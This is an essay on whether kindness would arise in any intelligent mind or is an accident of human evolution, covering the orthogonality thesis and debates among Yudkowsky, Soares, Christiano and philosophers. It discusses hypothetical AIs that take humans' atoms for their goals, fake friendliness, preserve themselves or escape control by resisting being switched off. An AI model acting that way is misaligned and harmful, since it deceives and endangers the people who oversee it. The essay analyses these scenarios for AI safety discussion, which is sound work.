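# Is Kindness a Product of Intelligence or an Accident of Human Evolution?

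## What it means for kindness to be convergent or contingent

People sometimes help creatures that can neither repay them nor punish them for refusing. A driver who finds an injured hedgehog at the side of the road, for example, might pay a vet to treat it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether any sufficiently intelligent mind would do the same. Some think humans care about other creatures because of particular events in hominid evolution and human culture, and that an intelligent mind with a different origin probably wouldn't. Others expect many kinds of mind to care at least a little, because they think that reasoning, living among other agents, or the messiness of minds tends to produce such care.

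The answer matters for AI because companies are building systems that may become far more capable than people. If most capable minds come to care about weaker ones, humans have some protection even from an AI whose makers got its goals wrong. If kindness is a human peculiarity, engineers have to build it into AI deliberately. Even faint care might be enough if an AI has little to gain by killing humanity. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to want what people intend), guessed in a reply to Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that doing so would increase an AI's resources by only a trillionth to a billionth.

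### Kindness and its neighbours

Kindness, in this dispute, means caring for its own sake that another being gets what it wants or needs, even when that being is too weak to repay or punish. Christiano explained the idea using cows in the discussion under Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Someone who merely liked the look of cows could be just as happy with better-looking cow-shaped objects, but Christiano claims that people also care a little about the actual cows getting what they want. Soares calls this "pseudokindness" because he thinks the ordinary word has too many other associations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes niceness in much the same way in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. A nice agent gives the preferences of others some intrinsic weight, and so does not kill the inhabitants of an alien civilisation merely because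 it could get away with it.

Cooperation is acting for mutual benefit, whatever the motive, so it doesn't require kindness. *Sympathetic Minds* (Yudkowsky, 2009) imagines aliens who trade with humanity and keep their treaties out of a calculated fear of reprisal, but feel no sympathy for humans. They would be dependable partners as long as humans could retaliate, but they would have no reason to stop for the hedgehog, which can't.

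Affective empathy is feeling something like another's emotion in response to it, as when a person winces because a stranger has dropped a rock on his toe. The person who winces may help or may just look away, and a vet can set a broken leg without sharing the animal's distress. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another being believes, wants or feels, with or without sharing the feeling. Swindlers rely on it heavily. In Yudkowsky's essay, "empathy" instead means predicting another mind by putting oneself in its place, and "sympathy" means sharing what it feels.

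Politeness is outward behaviour. A cashier who wishes every customer a good day may or may not care how the day goes. Yudkowsky's usual example of an uncaring mind is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He points out that such an AI might find smiling useful for managing the humans it still had to deal with.

Universalism is the view that all people, or all sentient beings, count morally, not only one's own group. A villager who nurses sick neighbours and cares nothing for foreigners is kind without being a universalist. Someone can also be a universalist without being kind. Carlsmith notes that a strict utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible, would in theory have a reason to replace existing people with something that turns matter into pleasure more efficiently. This utilitarian counts everyone's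 pleasure but gives no independent weight to anyone's wish to go on living.

### Goals and intelligence

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. For most people, money is instrumental and the welfare of their children is terminal. Kindness is terminal by definition, while cooperation is often instrumental.

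This distinction is easy to lose when discussing evolution. *Niceness is unnatural* (Soares, 2022) holds that humans are kind because their kinder ancestors had more children than their less kind siblings, presumably because they formed better alliances and were trusted more easily. But the driver who rescues a hedgehog is not trying to have more children. The reproductive advantage explains how people came to have the goal of helping, but it is not part of that goal. So evidence that kindness once helped people reproduce does not show that human kindness is secretly selfish, and no position in the dispute depends on that claim.

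A trait is convergent if most sufficiently intelligent minds develop it from many different starting points. It is contingent if it depends on particular causes that could easily have been absent. Believing that seven is prime is presumably convergent, while liking the smell of woodsmoke presumably isn't.

Some instrumental goals look convergent. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent that wants to count the grains of sand on a beach and one that wants to calculate the digits of pi would both do better by continuing to exist, so both have a reason to preserve themselves. Cooperation with powerful neighbours is plausibly convergent too. Kindness is a harder case, because calling it convergent means claiming that minds with different histories arrive at it as a terminal goal, and showing that kind behaviour is useful for reaching other goals does not establish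 that.

The same paper named the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could have almost any terminal goal (he calls such goals "final"). He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

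Bostrom's thesis depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and Bostrom would therefore call him intelligent. Bostrom similarly argues that even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, an agent could plan superbly and lack the faculty needed to understand them. A philosopher who counts moral insight as part of reason can therefore accept the thesis as stated. The thesis leaves open how good a real mind could become at planning without also gaining moral insight.

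### Possible minds and likely minds

The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom notes in the paper that he is claiming logical possibility, and that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligence any goal one chooses. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form, on which some possible agent pursues paperclips, from a strong form, on which this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in its self-reflection. The strong form removes one reason to expect such minds to be rare, but it doesn't establish how common they would be.

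People do confuse what is possible with what is likely. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper complains that advocates of AI safety prove that an unfriendly AI is possible and then talk as if they had shown it to be probable, or nearly certain. In a poll Cooper ran, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. With different wording, 10 of 13 picked options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the difference between the results suggests that the wording strongly influenced the answers, though we would also expect such a difference if many readers had never settled which claim they were accepting.

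The modest reading of the orthogonality thesis is hardly controversial. The economist Bryan Caplan doubted Yudkowsky's warnings about AI, but when Yudkowsky asked which steps of the argument he rejected, Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the similarly cautious claim that training a very capable planner does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare. Kindness could still be likely without being guaranteed. One brilliant, heartless agent would refute the claim that every intelligent mind is kind, but not the claim that most are. Since convergence is a claim about most minds, the orthogonality thesis cannot settle whether kindness is convergent. The thesis still matters to the debate about AI risk, since Müller and Cannon identify it as one of the two premises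 of the standard argument that AI threatens human existence.

Bostrom's one claim about likelihood, or at least about ease, was that an AI that counts sand or makes paperclips would be simpler to build than one with human-like values. He made it in 2012, before developers began training their most capable systems on huge amounts of human writing. Such training introduces a way for a mind to become kind that doesn't depend on convergence.

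### Intelligence, social life and inheritance

Optimists about kind machines tend to run three claims together:

- Intelligence alone produces kindness. A mind that reasons well enough comes to care about others, whatever it started out wanting and even if it grew up alone. Cooper describes one way this could happen: highly intelligent minds might tend to eliminate incoherent moralities until they reach particular motivations.
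- Intelligence together with social life produces kindness. Soares, who rejects this view, states it fairly: there may be few ways for a young mind to develop among agents with their own desires, with rewards for playing nicely and penalties for crossing them, and one of the common ways may be to take compassion into its core goals.
- A mind inherits kindness from human material. An AI that learns from what people have written picks up their values along with their knowledge.

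Only the claims about intelligence and about social life are claims of convergence. Inheritance is copying, so a machine that learned from humans could be kind even if kindness were an accident of primate history. A considerate chatbot is therefore evidence about how well training copies human traits. We can learn very little from it about what an alien would be like, or an AI that had developed without human examples.

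In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn statistical patterns from human text. These models inherit both values and knowledge from that text, so he thinks it is a mistake to treat the two as separate. This falls short as a reply to Bostrom, because values and knowledge that are acquired together in one kind of system may still be separable in another. Heylighen also argues more generally that an intelligence without values to determine what is relevant would have unmanageably many possibilities to consider, so no real intelligence could be separated from values in the way the thesis requires. Even if he is right, this shows only that a working mind needs a rich set of values of some sort, which need not include kindness.

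Yudkowsky has never denied that copying could work in principle. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that a good future requires goals with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals". He disagrees with Heylighen about how easily machines acquire that inheritance.

### Degrees of contingency

The claim that kindness is contingent can be weak or strong. In its weakest form, kindness might require only an evolved social species. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2009, writing that sympathy might exist among a significant fraction of intelligent aliens, since a feature of brains that arose once could arise again. Bostrom suggests that such aliens might be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and perhaps care about reputation. A creature could have all of these traits without being kind to anything weaker than itself.

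Kindness might instead need special conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, think it plausibly mattered that human ancestors lived in tribal groups, had a limited ability to deceive one another and could not track exactly how closely they were related. In the most contingent case, kindness might need something close to the actual history of our species. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that rerunning primate evolution would reliably produce kindness and true friendship. In *Human Values Are Contingent* (2025), they add that universalism also depended on cultural accidents, and they connect it with the spread of Christianity and its part in ending slavery.

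They also compare the odds that different kinds of mind would care about outsiders like us. They write that they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent or so of alien species did, a figure meant as an illustration rather than an estimate. They think such care is much more likely to arise in an alien society than in an AI that had grown by solving artificial problems and predicting human text.

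Whether a trait counts as convergent depends partly on which minds we compare. If kindness arises in nearly every social species and in nothing else, it is convergent among social species but contingent among minds in general. That would be a reason to expect kindness from social aliens. Before applying this to a machine, we would have to establish whether its training resembles social life in the respects that matter.

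### Four positions and how the dispute developed

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that human kindness came from peculiarities of hominid minds and societies, and that an AI will very probably lack it. A second view, which has a long history in philosophy, is that a mind that reasons well enough will find reasons to care about others. A third is that living among other agents tends to make minds kind. Soares tentatively attributes a similar view to Divia Eden, John Wentworth and advocates of shard theory, the idea that training builds a mind out of many drives tied to particular situations. Christiano argues more narrowly that many minds are fairly likely to have a small amount of kindness, because their preferences are numerous and messy.

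Most of the argument has taken place online, in essays and comments. In 2008 Yudkowsky mocked old magazine covers showing a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a wholly different evolutionary past would share the artist's tastes. *Sympathetic Minds*, published on 19 January 2009, similarly questioned whether such a creature would feel sympathy, and *Value is Fragile* followed ten days later. Bostrom's 2012 paper gave philosophers a formal statement to debate. In October 2022 Soares published *Niceness is unnatural*, which argued against people who hoped that social training would make AI compassionate.

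Christiano made his challenge in 2023, in comments on two of Soares's posts. He granted that intelligence does not automatically bring broad concern for other beings. But he disputed how confidently Soares and Yudkowsky expected an AI to care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms, when the only intelligent species anyone has observed does care slightly about the weak. Neither side persuaded the other, partly because they meant different things by "kindness". Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He and Yudkowsky restated their side in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its online supplement traces kindness back to early hominids' need to guess at one another's thoughts.

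## The case that kindness is an accident of human history

Soares and Yudkowsky argue from the premise that kinder hominids had a reproductive advantage. Selection favored kindness only because of that advantage, so in *Niceness is unnatural* Soares calls it a "mere correlate of fitness". The harder part is explaining how people came to want kindness for its own sake, and why other minds probably wouldn't.

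### How helping became an end in itself

Biologists often measure evolutionary success as inclusive genetic fitness, which counts one's own reproduction plus that of relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. A sister's reproduction counts half as much as one's own, because she has a 50 percent chance of sharing any given variation in her sibling's genome. In the essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky points out that nobody had the idea of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. Our ancestors therefore couldn't have aimed at inclusive fitness. They had separate desires, for things like food and company, that tended to lead to descendants.

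Yudkowsky and Soares explain kindness similarly. An early hominid who could calculate perfectly might help a neighbour whenever, and only when, the help would eventually benefit her or her relatives. She would have to remember every favour, know how closely everyone was related and predict who was about to betray her. Real hominids couldn't do this, but they could become fond of the people around them, and fondness led to roughly the same behaviour. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the two call such feelings heuristics, or rules of thumb, that evolved before humans were smart enough to solve these problems by explicit reasoning.

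In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a handful of genes could make a hominid truly friendly more easily than they could encode everything it would need to know to fake friendliness well. Looking friendly helped an early human survive, but a good fake had to know what a friend would do in each situation and whether anyone would catch the pretence. They make a similar argument about honesty. Our ancestors had to look honest in many situations before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe.

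On this account, friendship came from the need for allies in a tribe, and romantic love came from human mating patterns. Both then "blurred together" with family love into a general goodwill. People also used their own brains as a template for predicting others, which led them to wince at other people's injuries. This goodwill is broad enough to extend to a stranger, or to a hedgehog at the side of the road, even when helping brings no reproductive benefit.

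Some of these steps are better supported than others. Selection does work through reproduction, and the popularity of contraception shows that people want things other than descendants. But Yudkowsky and Soares are guessing, as they acknowledge, when they claim that family feeling spread to everyone because our ancestors were bad at tracking kinship. Christiano objects that humans can easily tell relatives from strangers and the strong from the weak, yet care a little about all of them. So an inability to calculate can't be what sustains kindness today. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that once helping had become a terminal goal, someone who learned that a hedgehog was no relation had no reason to stop caring about it. This reply works only if the goal formed before the ability to calculate did.

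### Soares's four propositions

Soares put forward four propositions in his essay:

1. There are many ways to do the work that kindness did for our ancestors without being kind. A reputation for honesty is one.
2. The form that kindness took in humans is highly detailed and depends on the particulars of their ancestral environment and their brains. Filling in the details differently would probably produce something that is not "nice" in any sense that matters to us.
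3. Empathy, and other critical parts of human niceness, seem to depend on quirks in how human minds are put together.
4. An AI would probably lose whatever niceness it had once it began to notice and resolve conflicts among its own goals.

The claim about detail is the most distinctive of these, because it applies even to minds that solve the problem of trust as humans do, by adopting some of their partners' goals. Soares lists ways such a mind could still differ from ours. It might adopt many of a partner's goals or only a few, and give them more or less weight. Its patience might last for decades or run out after one mistake. It would need some defence against exploiters and people who fake goodwill, and it would be sensitive to some kinds of cheating and blind to others. It would also draw its own line between tolerating someone and befriending them.

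Humans often behave worse when they gain power, and they have learned to watch for it. Soares suggests that an alien mind might be corrupted by a slightly different type of power, in a slightly different way. People wouldn't know what to guard against, so a partner that had been reliable for years could turn on them without warning.

Soares thinks we should expect this much variation. Kindness was one step removed from reproduction, and he would be surprised if such a subgoal could form in only one way. If selection had rewarded kindness directly, many lineages might have arrived at the same version of it. He also mentions the hardware involved, "calorie-constrained massively-parallel slow-firing neurons built according to DNA", because the same pressures acting on different hardware could produce a different goal.

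How much this proves depends on how closely another mind has to match ours. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are six settings that vary independently. One mind in a million will qualify if each setting has to fall within a particular tenth of its range, compared with one in 64 if each only has to fall in the right half. Soares expects a very dissimilar mind to end up "quite far" from what humans would recognise as niceness, but he doesn't show how wide the acceptable range is. The calculation also assumes that one wrong setting spoils the result, whereas Christiano thinks the factors behind kindness add up.

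A trait can be full of accidental detail and still be common. An octopus's retina is wired quite differently from a human one, yet eyes that form images have evolved many times. Similarly, Soares has a strong case that aliens wouldn't share the exact human form of niceness, but a weaker case that they wouldn't care, even slightly, whether another being gets what it wants.

### Aliens who calculate kinship

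In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine aliens that were good at mathematics before they began to live in larger groups. Evolution might have given them precise instincts about kinship, so that one of these aliens knows that a certain individual shares 50 percent of its provenance, as a full sibling would on Earth, and another only 12.5 percent, as a first cousin would.

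A standard rule in biology shows how such a creature might behave. William Hamilton worked out in the 1960s that a gene for helping relatives can spread when

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper.

If sharing a meal reduces the alien's fitness by one unit, it should share with a sibling who would gain more than two units and with a cousin who would gain more than eight. No benefit to an unrelated neighbour would be large enough unless the alien could expect the neighbour to return the favour. For that case, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine alliances based on explicit mutual understanding. These aliens could raise families, keep treaties and perhaps build cities without developing a feeling of kinship that could extend to anyone at all, so they would not help the hedgehog.

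The supplement also mentions an old idea from science fiction, that aliens with the family structure of ants would not need general goodwill. Ant workers are much more closely related to their queen than members of a similarly sized human organisation are to one another. A colony can therefore work together well without anything like friendship between strangers.

These examples make it plausible that a species could be highly cooperative without being kind, but they provide little evidence of how often that would happen. The mathematical aliens have to become good at calculation before they live in large groups. That order may be unusual if the demands of group life are part of why larger brains evolve, as one prominent hypothesis about primates proposes. The aliens' treaties would also require a way to detect liars. If caring about one's partners were the easiest way to be trusted, the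 aliens might develop general goodwill after all.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Yudkowsky made similar arguments long before the book. Soares's point about settings applies the argument of Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* to kindness. In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide*, published a day after that essay in 2009, a human expedition meets two alien species. One eats most of its own young. *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, by the novelist Peter Watts, calls its civilisation "peaceful, scientific, and undeniably moral". The other, the Super Happy People, wants to abolish suffering and is willing to alter human minds to do it.

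Soares says that his claim about detail is reflected in *Three Worlds Collide* and in another piece, "Kindness to Kin". The Super Happy People illustrate it better than the baby-eaters do because they are clearly not indifferent. They want to relieve the suffering of strangers, as a kind human does, but they give much less weight to whether the strangers want their minds left alone. Many readers would consider that a disaster. Yudkowsky introduced the story as an illustration of some points in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. It can illustrate a combination of traits we hadn't thought of, but it isn't evidence of how many real species have that combination.

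### Curiosity, robot arms and submarines

Curiosity makes it easier to understand the claim that kindness is one of many ways to do a job. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that any capable mind must investigate things it doesn't understand. Humans do this partly because they enjoy finding things out. Another mind could instead estimate the value of information, which is roughly how much better its decisions would be if it knew the answer.

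Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a discoloured patch of ground hides treasure worth 500 coins, and digging costs two coins. The expected profit is three coins, so a mind that wants coins will dig even if it doesn't enjoy digging. It could even allow for surprises it can't foresee, by noticing that odd patches of ground have held treasure in the past. Yudkowsky and Soares say the same reasoning could apply to friendship. A mind that wants allies can work out when helping will win them, and if it doesn't already care about others, this gives it no reason to start.

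A mind that calculates the value of information still does nearly everything that made curiosity useful, because it learns about the world. But calculating the value of allies doesn't replace kindness in the same way, because it gives a mind no reason to help those too weak to be useful to it. Helping them is what separates kindness from cooperation, so if other minds do use this calculation instead of kindness, the weak lose that help.

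The supplement's best-known analogy compares biological arms with robot arms. Robot arms are made of metal and run on electricity, but someone who had studied only biological arms might expect them to need soft skin to bend and a blood-like fluid to carry power. Our arms have skin and blood mostly because these were easy to evolve. Soares makes the same point with horses in *Niceness is unnatural*, where he writes that a person who knew only biology might expect every powerful vehicle to taste good when cooked.

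The robot arm shows that we can't infer what a job requires from a single example of something that does it. But applying the analogy to kindness assumes that kindness is like blood, which an engineer can leave out. Kindness might be more like a joint, which robot arms also have because a rigid arm can't reach around things. The analogy doesn't show which features of a mind an engineer could leave out.

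The submarine analogy has a similar limitation. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that submarines move through the water just fine without quite swimming, which is a good reason to doubt that an AI has to share human feelings to do what humans do. Yet fast submarines and whales are both streamlined, because water resists them in the same way. Whether dealing with other agents similarly pushes different minds towards kindness is a question about social life, which a comparison with submarines can't settle.

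### Why AI might be less kind than aliens

The guess that perhaps only 1 percent of alien species would care about outsiders still allows for kindness elsewhere in the universe. Aliens would presumably have evolved among neighbours with brains like their own, and many might have had allies to win and young to raise. Yudkowsky and Soares think kindness is much less likely to arise spontaneously in an AI because its training has so little in common with that history.

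An AI in training doesn't have to find a mate or survive in a band of hunter-gatherers. Yudkowsky and Soares add that learning to predict what people say about betraying a friend is very different from needing friends. They think an AI can learn to imitate friendly people without becoming friendly, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that the method of training matters. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases, each one of four letters, or two bits, so the whole genome comes to about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The plan for a brain had to fit within that space, which strongly favoured simple solutions such as real friendship. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every parameter of an AI directly. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models they discuss, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up about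 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times the size of the genome. A system that large has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it has less need than our ancestors did for the shortcut of real friendship. They acknowledge that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions.

This comparison leaves out what people learn after birth. A child's brain changes a vast number of connections as it learns, and it isn't limited to what fits in the genome. Advocates of shard theory therefore tend to compare AI training with learning during one person's lifetime and consider evolution a poor analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warning against expecting to "raise the AI like a child". They argue that the effects of human culture depend on how it interacts with human brains in particular, and that a different species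 would have reacted differently to the same upbringing. The disagreement then depends on how much of kindness comes from inborn drives, which we can't infer from the size of the genome.

The order of events also makes kindness less likely in AI. Humans became kind while they were still poor at calculation, and evolution has had little time to act on them since they improved. Developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, so training could remove a kind impulse once the system found behavior that received more reward. Christiano, who rejects most of the argument, finds this part persuasive. But he thinks it holds only if kindness is a disadvantage during training, and developers often reward their systems for being considerate.

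### Is it more than a plausible story?

An evolutionary explanation can fit everything we know and still be wrong, and nobody can rerun hominid evolution to check this one. Yudkowsky and Soares call their own account of empathy oversimplified. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they say that biologists are still exploring guesses about how such traits evolved. They expect that at least one vital cause remains undiscovered. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's work more broadly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. These critics have a stake in the dispute, since they were answering people who had said that their company, Mechanize, would help destroy the world.

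The missing cause is a good reason to doubt that anyone could recreate human kindness by putting AIs in a simulated tribe, but a much weaker reason to think that kindness is rare. If we don't know which causes were essential, we don't know how common they are, and the missing one might be present in every social species.

Soares responds to the objection that he may have the mechanism wrong by arguing that the true account of how human minds work, whatever it is, will be full of specifics that could have been otherwise. That seems right, but the same is true of eyes, which evolved independently many times. He needs evidence that kindness seldom results when the specifics vary, and we would have to look for it in other animals and artificial agents.

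Yudkowsky and Soares observe that most evolved organisms are not kind in the way humans are, and that lions routinely kill other lions' cubs so they can have more of their own. Since lions live in groups, the example shows that evolution and social life together don't guarantee kindness, even towards one's own species. It is weaker evidence about intelligent species, because lions can't reason about what they are doing.

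Alex Turner, who helped to develop shard theory, objected to the title of Soares's essay, "Niceness is unnatural." He considers it false because niceness occurs often and reliably in nature, and he suggested "contingent" instead of "unnatural." Soares could accept that change without giving up any of his four propositions. But if niceness does appear reliably across many lineages, its causes can't be very peculiar to hominids, and Soares would have to argue that what other animals have is too different from human kindness to count.

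### Copying kindness without repeating the history

A trait with an unlikely origin can still be easy to copy. Another critic of Soares's essay, who had reviewed many of the posts on shard theory, agreed that niceness won't appear by default but argued that the design of human minds "screens off" the history behind it. Once we know how a kind mind works, also knowing how it came about doesn't help us predict what it will do. Engineers could then try to reproduce the design with ordinary machine-learning tools, without DNA or slow neurons.

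We think this objection succeeds against any claim that kindness can't exist without hominid history. Soares and Yudkowsky don't make that claim. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that getting AI to want the right things doesn't seem theoretically impossible, but they doubt that anyone can do it without many decades of work and unlimited retries. Researchers also don't know exactly which drives make people kind, and some of those drives might work only in a creature with a human body that grows up at human speed in a human family. The reviewer also thought that getting an AI to care about other agents at all, for their own sake, was one of the hard parts of the problem.

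A related objection is that nobody supervised natural selection, as Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. AI developers can pause training, test a system on cleverly designed cases and change what they don't like, and they have customers and laws to satisfy. These advantages weaken any inference from "evolution produced kindness only by luck" to "developers will need the same luck". The size of the advantage depends on whether developers can use tests to distinguish a system that cares from one that only behaves as if it does. A developer who wants kindness has to make that distinction, although evolution didn't have to because it acted on behaviour and its results.

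### Aggression is contingent too

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the psychologist Steven Pinker use the same style of reasoning to reach a more comforting conclusion. They argue that humans are aggressive and want to dominate one another because they evolved in competition with other humans, and that intelligence alone doesn't create these desires. In their view, a machine that never had to fight for status would not want to rule unless somebody gave it that desire. People who think kindness is an accident of primate history have reason to take this argument seriously, because the desire to dominate seems to come from the same history.

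Yudkowsky usually replies that an AI doesn't need to hate people to hurt them, as he wrote in the list of claims he put to Caplan. A paperclip maximizer would be indifferent to humans, but it could turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips. Similarly, builders who flatten an anthill usually aren't trying to dominate the ants.

On this reply, lacking one accident, the love of power, doesn't make up for lacking the other, kindness. In humans, the love of power drives people to secure resources and remove threats. A mind without it could do the same things by calculation, just as it could use calculation in place of curiosity, and the people in its way would be no better off. But a mind without kindness towards the weak usually has nothing to gain by calculating how to help them.

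LeCun and Pinker are still right about part of the danger. If aggression is an accident of evolution, we have less reason to fear an AI that is cruel or vengeful, or that wants to rule for the pleasure of it. The remaining danger is that an AI could take what people need because doing so serves its goals and the gain outweighs any slight concern it might have for them.

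## The case that reasoning well leads to caring about others

Rationalists about ethics think good reasoning can show an agent what to care about, as well as how to get what it already wants. On this view, an AI that took what people need for its own goals would be making a mistake, and an intelligent enough AI would notice the mistake. If they are right, a mind doesn't need hominid ancestors to become kind, just as it doesn't need them to work out that there is no largest prime number.

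The argument has four premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
2. A good enough general reasoner will discover these truths.
3. A rational agent that recognises a moral truth will want to act on it.
4. The moral truths include a requirement to care about others for their own sake, even those too weak to repay.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) uses the term "the Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combined claim that objective moral truths exist, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, and that it would be motivated to act on them. He is sceptical, and remarks on how benign a universe would be if its laws guaranteed that every sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would strive for the good.

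An argument with four uncertain premises can be much weaker than any one of them. Someone who is 80 percent confident of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 41 percent confident of all four. The blogger Matthew Adelstein defends the argument in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. He is about 85 percent confident of moral realism but near 50 percent confident of the orthogonality thesis. If the thesis fails only when the whole argument succeeds, he must be about 59 percent confident that the other three premises are all true, given moral realism.

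### Three routes from reason to concern for others

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer starts from much the same biology as Yudkowsky and Soares: our ancestors helped their relatives and returned favours. Once they could talk, they could ask one another for reasons. A hunter who takes the largest share of the meat can't persuade the group by saying "because it's me", since anyone could say that. He might say that he made the kill, but then whoever makes the next kill can claim the largest share too. Singer thinks this process is hard to stop, and compares reasoning to an escalator that carries people further than they meant to go. Someone who accepts that his interests don't count for more just because they are his can ask why his tribe's interests should count for more than another tribe's, and eventually why his species' should.

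In this account, the pressure to reason impartially comes from having to justify oneself to others. An agent powerful enough to ignore everyone's objections does not face that pressure, and a cunning one could give impartial reasons in public without believing them. Singer himself accepted for much of his career that someone could be a consistent egoist without reasoning badly.

Christine Korsgaard, working in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, tries to give an argument that applies even to an agent that needs nobody. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that a creature able to reflect on its desires has to decide which of them give it reasons to act. It decides by appealing to some idea of who it is, such as a parent or a doctor. But these roles matter to it only because it is the kind of creature that needs reasons, so if it takes any of its reasons seriously, it has to value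 its own capacity to reflect. She then argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, are public. When a victim asks his tormentor "How would you like it if I did that to you?", the tormentor realises that he would object and expect his objection to count. He then has to admit that the victim's objection counts too.

Critics mostly attack the step from valuing one's own agency to valuing everyone else's. I could value my agency because it is mine, and grant that you value yours in the same way, without concluding that I have any reason to protect yours. Allan Gibbard objected that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be thoroughly coherent. A paperclip maximizer might not even take Korsgaard's first step, because it could regard its own agency as just a tool for making paperclips. A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) adds that Kantian arguments apply only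 to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and that a machine could be extremely good at manipulating its environment without having any of these.

Derek Parfit argued that some desires are irrational in themselves. His example was a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, even though a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less. Adelstein thinks a superintelligence would see its preference for paperclips over pleasure as irrational in the same way. He also agrees with Parfit that the line between oneself and others is arbitrary, and so thinks an agent that cared about its own pain would come to care about everyone's.

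The philosopher Sharon Street disputes the claim that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is necessarily irrational. In an example that Petersen discusses in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), she imagines Hortense, who has this indifference and books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Street then describes a creature whose psychology changes each week so that on Tuesdays it feels pain but doesn't mind it. This creature could be indifferent to future Tuesdays without any conflict. If Street is right, Hortense seems irrational because her attitudes conflict with each other. A paperclip maximizer has no such conflict, since it wants paperclips every day. Rationalists therefore have to claim that a desire can be irrational even when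 it conflicts with nothing else the agent wants.

### Could a machine see the point and miss it?

In 2010, David Chalmers considered what Kant's view that full rationality brings morality would mean for AI. If Kant was right and AIs designed ever more intelligent AIs, each generation might also be more moral than the last. Chalmers leaned towards the opposite view, and he saw a drawback even if Kant was right, because people would find it harder to choose the values of later systems.

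Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual warnings about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to see a task in a wider setting. A program that plays Go, for example, would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think about robbing a bank to bribe its opponent could never think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

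Häggström replies that the program could consider both thoughts, but a good reasoner also avoids false beliefs. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins", then nothing matters more than winning, and a more intelligent program would be less likely to believe otherwise. If the phrase means something independent of the program's goals, such as "reduces suffering", the program could agree that something matters more than winning and keep playing. Müller and Cannon therefore need moral truths that also motivate those who recognize them. They acknowledge that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, but think their opponents have to defend that assumption.

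The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Adelstein quotes, expresses the same doubt about the paperclip maximizer. It is supposed to have mastered human moral philosophy, if only to deceive people, yet never use that knowledge to question its own goal. Aaronson acknowledges that this is possible but denies that it's "trivial."

### Discovering moral truths

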